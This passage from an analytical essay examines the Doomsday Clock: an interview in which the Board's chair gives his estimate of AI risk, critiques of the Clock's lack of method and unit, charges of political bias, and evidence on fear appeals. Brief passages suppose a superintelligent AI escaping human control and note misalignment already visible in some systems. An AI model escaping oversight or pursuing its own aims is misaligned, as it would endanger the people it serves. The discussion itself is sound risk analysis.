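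Holz's figure is consistent with Bronson's remark two years earlier, since a person can give an event a 15% chance and still be unconvinced that it will happen. Shapira complained that "not yet convinced" sounds like a verdict and that a probability would have told the public more. Holz agreed that this was fair, and said the Board had discussed whether "AI risk" should mean a threat multiplier or only the outcome in which a superintelligent system does something drastic. He said the likelihood of that outcome was harder to compare with that of nuclear war because of the "cloud of uncertainty" around AI. He also said his own figure would probably have been different five years earlier, but not whether it would have been lower. Bronson was describing the Board's position and Holz his own, so their remarks do not show that the Board has changed its mind.

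Shapira objected that somebody could read the 2026 statement without learning that the Board's chair thought the danger was this large. Holz replied that the Board does discuss misalignment, and that misalignment is one reason the Board calls AI a growing concern and underlies its call for regulation and guardrails. "At least that's what I have in mind when I read this document," he said. He expected the Board to become more specific about its different concerns with AI over the years.

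Shapira is right about the text. When the Board mentioned guardrails in 2026, it was discussing the use of AI to make biological weapons. Such guardrails prevent people from getting dangerous help from an AI system, but they would not necessarily stop a system pursuing its own aims. Nothing in the text would suggest misalignment to a reader who was not already thinking of it.

Holz also said that the Board treats the dangers equally, "because they're all equally a concern". This would explain why the Board does not rank AI above nuclear weapons, as Shapira wanted it to, but not why it mentioned deepfakes and space-based missile interceptors without naming misalignment.

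They disagreed about priorities because they judged the risk of nuclear war differently. Shapira thought that humanity could probably survive a few more decades with a nuclear risk of perhaps 1% a year, whereas a superintelligent AI that escaped control would leave no second chance. Holz found the 1% very optimistic. He thought that the world had had at best an even chance of surviving the Cold War, and that a three-sided arms race between the United States, Russia and China would be less stable than the two-sided one. Even Shapira's figure supports taking nuclear war seriously. A risk of 1% a year amounts to about 21% over the 24 years to 2050, slightly more than the top of Holz's range for uncontrolled AI.

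Holz's other reason for the Board's reticence was that it tries to avoid making too many predictions, and a superintelligent AI that nobody can control is still a prediction. But the Board does not apply this rule consistently. Its 2026 statement prominently features mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Nobody has made a mirror cell, but the Board warned that one could plausibly escape the normal controls on growth, spread through all ecosystems and eventually cause widespread death among humans, other animals and plants.

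The stronger distinction between the two is how much experts agree. In late 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a detailed assessment of mirror life and urged researchers not to create it, and others endorsed their conclusions the following year. Experts on AI remain divided, as the Board noted in 2024. That is a good reason for the Board to describe the danger from misalignment as disputed, which it could do in a sentence. Holz himself told Shapira that misalignment was already visible in some AI systems, so the Board could discuss present evidence as well as forecasts.

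At least one other Board member, Jon Wolfsthal, has gone further than Holz. He endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation", and urged governments to act. After Shapira read out the endorsement, Holz said that he agreed and that this was consistent with the Clock statement. The call for governments to act is consistent with the statement, but the Board has published no claim close to "almost certainly".

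Holz also told Shapira that a pause in AI development, a stronger remedy than the Board had proposed, would probably be better for the world, but he doubted it was achievable while companies were investing so heavily and governments were competing. He compared a pause with the abolition of nuclear weapons, a goal many people share but nobody expects to reach within a year. In the meantime, he said, governments should regulate AI and require major investment in safety, just as they had negotiated limits on nuclear weapons without abolishing them.

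## Criticism since 2010: does the Clock measure risk, and does the warning work?

Shapira wanted the Board to say more about AI but did not want it to give up the Clock. Other critics doubt that the Clock measures danger at all, or that an annual warning makes anyone safer. The Bulletin has given people reason to judge the Clock as a measure. Benedict called it a metaphor, but in 2019 the Bulletin described it as a "universally recognized indicator" of the world's vulnerability to catastrophe, and people expect an indicator to rise and fall with whatever it indicates.

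### The missing method

In *Slate* in 2018, Alex Barasch criticised the Bulletin for neither explaining its method nor trying to quantify it. Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, asked where the formal methodology was and whether anyone had peer-reviewed it. The Clock's keepers do not claim to have a formal methodology, and Holz told Shapira that there is "no math involved". Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who chaired the Board of Sponsors in 2018, called the number "frankly arbitrary" in a January 2018 interview in The New Republic, *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*

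Expert judgement can still produce a measurement. Weather forecasters use some judgement, and anyone can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. The Clock's settings don't allow a check like this, because the Board has not said how a world at 85 seconds to midnight would differ from one at 170.

Krauss's defence was that people should pay attention to the direction of a move, not the number. He thought they could argue much more effectively about whether the world was becoming more dangerous than about whether two minutes was the right setting. This fairly describes what the Board does each year, but the claim that attracts most attention, that the Clock is closer to midnight than ever, depends on the number. Krauss himself thought it significant that the 2018 setting equalled the record, and Holz told Shapira that 2026 was the most dangerous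 moment in the Clock's history. To justify that claim, the Board needs settings comparable over eight decades, but the people who chose them mostly asked only whether things had become better or worse since the last time.

### Treaties and the Cuban Missile Crisis

Keith Payne, an American defence analyst, argued in *National Review* in January 2010 that the Clock's keepers exaggerated how much nuclear tests and arms control agreements matter. The Clock's history partly supports him. Five of the seven moves away from midnight before 2007 followed arms treaties, and not all of those treaties slowed the arms race for long. In 1972, after the superpowers agreed to limit their missile launchers, Rabinowitch moved the hand back two minutes. The hand moved three minutes forward in 1974, partly because both sides had kept fitting missiles with several warheads each.

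Holz gives treaties more credit. He told Shapira that the world had cut its nuclear weapons from more than 70,000 to about 13,000, that New START had helped cap them, and that fewer weapons make a nuclear war less likely. Fewer weapons would certainly make the worst war less destructive, but it is harder to establish that they make war less likely, and people who trust deterrence often deny it. Payne's objection is therefore partly a disagreement about what prevents war, and a better formula for the Clock would not resolve it.

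The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known objection to the Clock as a measure of risk in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He pointed out that the Clock was closer to midnight in a "far calmer 2007", at five minutes, than in October 1962, when it stood at seven minutes and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Part of the difference comes from the decision to count climate change. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* quoted Stephen Schwartz, who said this decision made it "impossible" to compare later settings with those from before 2007. That weakens Pinker's example but not his argument, because he could have chosen 2002, when the Clock also stood at seven minutes to midnight and its keepers were not yet counting climate change.

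The Bulletin has a better reply. Benedict wrote that nobody moved the hand during the Cuban missile crisis because too little was known about the standoff or how it would end. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020), although critical of the Clock, accepted this. It argued that the crisis began and ended too quickly for the Clock to respond, and that the Clock's keepers could not have known about Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who argued against using a nuclear torpedo. But this explains only why the hand didn't move in October 1962. *Deja Vu and Nuclear Roulette* (Wargowski, 2022) recounts that the Bulletin published editorials about the crisis from December 1962 to February 1963. The hand still didn't move, although everyone knew by then how the crisis had ended.

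The other part of the reply is that the crisis had passed by those later months, and Rabinowitch wanted the Clock to follow lasting conditions. Benedict pointed out that the two governments then set up a direct line between their leaders and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, after which the hand moved back to twelve minutes to midnight.

This makes the 1962 setting consistent with the Clock's purpose, but it does not make the setting accurate. The Clock need not move after every dangerous incident, but a near-catastrophe should prompt the Bulletin to ask whether the existing setting was too optimistic. The weapons and poor communications that made the Cuban missile crisis so dangerous were already there in 1960, when Rabinowitch moved the hand back from two minutes to seven. The crisis was evidence that he had underestimated the danger, and the Bulletin has never revised the setting in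 light of what historians have since learned.

The present Board also pays more attention to short crises than Rabinowitch did. Its 2026 reasons included four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, a shorter confrontation than the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. If the Board would move the hand for a crisis like the Cuban one, its settings and Rabinowitch's measure slightly different things. Pinker is right that the settings cannot show that 2007 was more dangerous than 1962, but they cannot show the opposite either, since a calm year can still carry a high risk of war.

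### What a second is worth

The Clock also lacks a fixed unit. Readers can compare two moves by the number of seconds or by the share of the remaining time to midnight that each move used up.

| Move towards midnight | Seconds moved | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 240 | 57% |
| 1953 | 60 | 33% |
| 2017 | 30 | 17% |
| 2018 | 30 | 20% |
| 2020 | 20 | 17% |
| 2023 | 10 | 10% |
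| 2025 | 1 | 1% |
| 2026 | 4 | 4% |
| 2017 to 2026, all six moves | 95 | 53% |

In 1949, after the Soviet Union acquired the bomb, the Clock's hand moved from 420 seconds before midnight to 180. From 2017 to 2026 it moved from 180 seconds to 85. Measured by the share of the remaining time lost, danger increased about as much in the past decade as it did in 1949. The 1949 move was two and a half times as large in seconds.

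The same problem affects moves away from midnight. Measured in minutes, the Clock's greatest improvement came in 1991, at the end of the Cold War, when the hand moved from ten minutes to midnight to seventeen. Measured proportionally, it came in 1960, when the move from two minutes to seven multiplied the distance by 3.5, compared with 1.7 in 1991. Few people would say that the superpowers' restraint in the late 1950s did more for human safety than the end of the Cold War, so the proportional reading gives a strange result here.

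Krauss came close to endorsing that reading in 2018. He told The New Republic that the "real estate" between the hand and midnight was shrinking, and that later moves would probably be smaller because people want some of it left. He did not give a rule for how much smaller, and the Board does not seem to have one. It moved the hand 30 seconds in 2017, when Trump had just taken office, but only ten in 2023, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. The 2023 move was also smaller as a share of the remaining distance to midnight. It is hard to believe the Board thought the danger grew less during 2022 than during 2016.

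### Probabilities beside the setting

Shapira asked Holz to express the danger as a probability, his P(doom). Holz defined doom as the end of civilisation from any cause over roughly a century. Some people might survive, but without electricity or functioning governments. He said he would be shocked if the true figure were below 20%, and that his estimates peaked at 30 or 40%, "maybe up to fifty percent". This is his own estimate, and it covers far more than his figure for losing control of AI.

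A probability like this can be converted from one period to another. If the risk were the same every year, a 35% chance over a century would mean an annual risk of about 0.43%, because 1 − (1 − 0.0043)^100 ≈ 0.35. The Clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight can't be converted into an annual or a 100-year probability.

People can also check probabilities against each other. Later in the interview Holz described a nuclear risk of 1% a year as very optimistic. A constant 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century, well above the top of his range for all causes together. Both answers could be right if he expects the yearly risk to fall, or thinks that civilisation would survive many nuclear wars. If he had given only Clock settings in seconds, people might not have noticed the apparent conflict.

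Holz would like to bring some of this discipline to the Clock. He told Shapira that he was working on a "doomsday equation". Historical frequencies are little help because civilisation has not yet ended, so he would have to start from stated assumptions about how likely each danger is and how the dangers affect one another. He hoped the equation might inform the Clock's setting, but thought the work worthwhile either way because it forced him to write down and defend every term.

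Shapira suggested that the Board estimate the probability first and then choose the setting. The Board could keep the Clock for publicity and publish a table translating each setting into a probability. Holz said he loved the idea.

A table would give future Clock settings the unit they lack, but it could not do the same for old settings, because no one recorded probabilities for them. It might also make a guess look like a finding. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* had already criticized the Clock's "faux precision", and a figure such as 35.2% would be worse. The Board could reduce this problem by publishing the range of its members' estimates. Even a wide range would show readers whether the move from 89 to 85 seconds reflected a rise of one percentage point or ten, and how much the members disagreed.

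### Permanent alert

Better measurement would not settle whether the Clock works as a warning. Pinker quoted a founder of the Bulletin as saying that its purpose was "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality". Krauss argued more gently that governments will do nothing about dangers that do not worry the public, so scientists should alert people to them, using emotional tools if they have to. In describing itself, the Bulletin also promises to "inject hope into the conversation" by suggesting things people can do.

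Barasch objected that putting humanity on "permanent, blanket high-alert" helps neither policy nor science. Ball thought the image of 90 seconds left suggested it was too late to act. He compared the Clock, which has never stood further than 17 minutes from midnight, to a risk scale from 1 to 100 that never reads below 99. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Langsdorf drew only the last part of the clock face and her successors have used almost all of that part. But most people know clocks better than the Bulletin's history, so even 17 minutes to midnight looks late to them.

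The small recent moves have made the problem worse. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?* (2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein found something almost comic in counting down to doomsday in ever smaller steps, and thought a clock that counted milliseconds might seem farcical. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), a reporter who had followed the announcements for a decade felt "numb and cynical".

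Joseph Cirincione, a former president of the Ploughshares Fund, which pays for work against nuclear weapons, told 404 Media that he shared some of this concern. He believed the setting was accurate but feared that so close to midnight "the metric loses its power". These judgements can both be right, because the Clock's roles as a measure and a warning conflict. If a danger stays high for decades, an accurate reading will hardly move, but an announcement needs something new to attract attention. A one-second move like that of 2025 gives reporters a new record but very little information about how the danger has changed.

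Cirincione would still keep the Clock, because others have tried to replace it and "none of them have come close". Krauss changed his mind and, according to The Spectator Australia, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* after the 2023 announcement that it was "time to retire the clock". He said its founders had intended it for a narrower purpose.

### Political bias

A warning is also less persuasive to people who think it comes from political opponents. Anton (2010), in *Doomsday Clock is an inapt tool to measure security*, wrote that the only reliable thing about the Clock was its partisanship. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) blamed an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events" that treated the United States as the main source of instability. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) called the latest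 move a political performance in support of a progressive narrative.

Benedict replied that human survival is not a political agenda, and that the hand had moved as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones. The history of the settings supports her against Anton. Republicans held the White House for six of the eight moves away from midnight, including the largest, and for only a little over half of the moves towards it, which is not what one would expect from a panel that favoured Democrats.

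The charge is stronger if it is about ideas on security rather than political parties. The Bulletin moved the hand back in response to treaties signed by three Republican presidents, Nixon, Reagan and George H. W. Bush. But someone who thinks stronger American forces prevent wars would have moved it at other times. The Heritage Foundation also had some grounds for its complaint in 2020, when the Board's examples included America's reluctance to extend New START, but in 2023 the Board mainly blamed Russia.

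Cirincione, by contrast, wanted the Bulletin to discuss President Trump's mental fitness in January 2026. He predicted that it would not, because experts do not want to seem partisan. 404 Media reported that the speakers mentioned Trump many times but did not discuss his mental fitness.

### Evidence on the Clock's effects

The Bulletin's evidence for the Clock's influence is mostly about attention. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, told 404 Media that traffic to its website was up and that more people were reading about nuclear weapons, climate change and technologies such as AI. She doubted that a plain statement by a group of scientists would have the same global reach, and she is probably right. But people may also read more about nuclear war because the news is more frightening. Reading about a danger is also only the first step in Krauss's argument, since voters would then have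 to become concerned enough to press their governments, and the governments would have to respond.

The economist Joel Slemrod used the Clock's settings as a measure of public fear in a 1986 study of whether fear of nuclear war discourages Americans from saving. He found that people saved less when the hand was closer to midnight. This finding cannot show how the Clock itself affects people, because the events behind each move of the hand could have frightened savers directly.

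Critics who say that the Clock does harm have a similar difficulty. In *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (Scientific American, 2018), Tom Vaughan argued that the Clock encourages despair and fatalism and may make the threats worse. Pinker, in an essay adapted from his book, wrote that "moaning that we're doomed" will not make the world safer. His evidence includes a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the world's future looks grim and so "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes and disputes his evidence.

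That result would be more worrying if Pinker had shown that other respondents were much less likely to agree. Even then, pessimism about the future might have many causes besides public warnings, and people can look after their families and still vote for arms control. To isolate the Clock's effect, researchers could show a Clock statement to two randomly chosen groups but include the clock face and setting for only one. They could then compare how many people in each group wrote to a representative over the following month.

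Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat, provides indirect evidence. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a modest 0.29 standard deviations relative to comparison groups, enough to move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile. The analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Messages worked better when they told people they could do something effective about the threat, and when they asked for a single action rather than a repeated one.

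These findings count against Ball's suggestion that catastrophic messages may hinder action as much as climate denial does, but they support his view that hope matters. They did not come from tests of the Clock, so they may not apply to it. Many fear appeals concern health, where a frightened person can book a vaccination or a screening test, but individuals have no similarly direct way to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The experiments also provide little evidence about how people respond to much the same warning every January for decades.

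The Bulletin does tell people what they can do. Benedict advised them to learn about the dangers, discuss them with others and tell their representatives that they do not want more of their taxes spent on nuclear weapons or fossil fuel subsidies. Krauss said the Board tries to explain each year which policies would allow it to move the hand back. In the meta-analysis, fear appeals were more effective when they included this kind of information, but the Bulletin provides it in the text accompanying the Clock, so someone who sees only a headline about 85 seconds to midnight will miss it.
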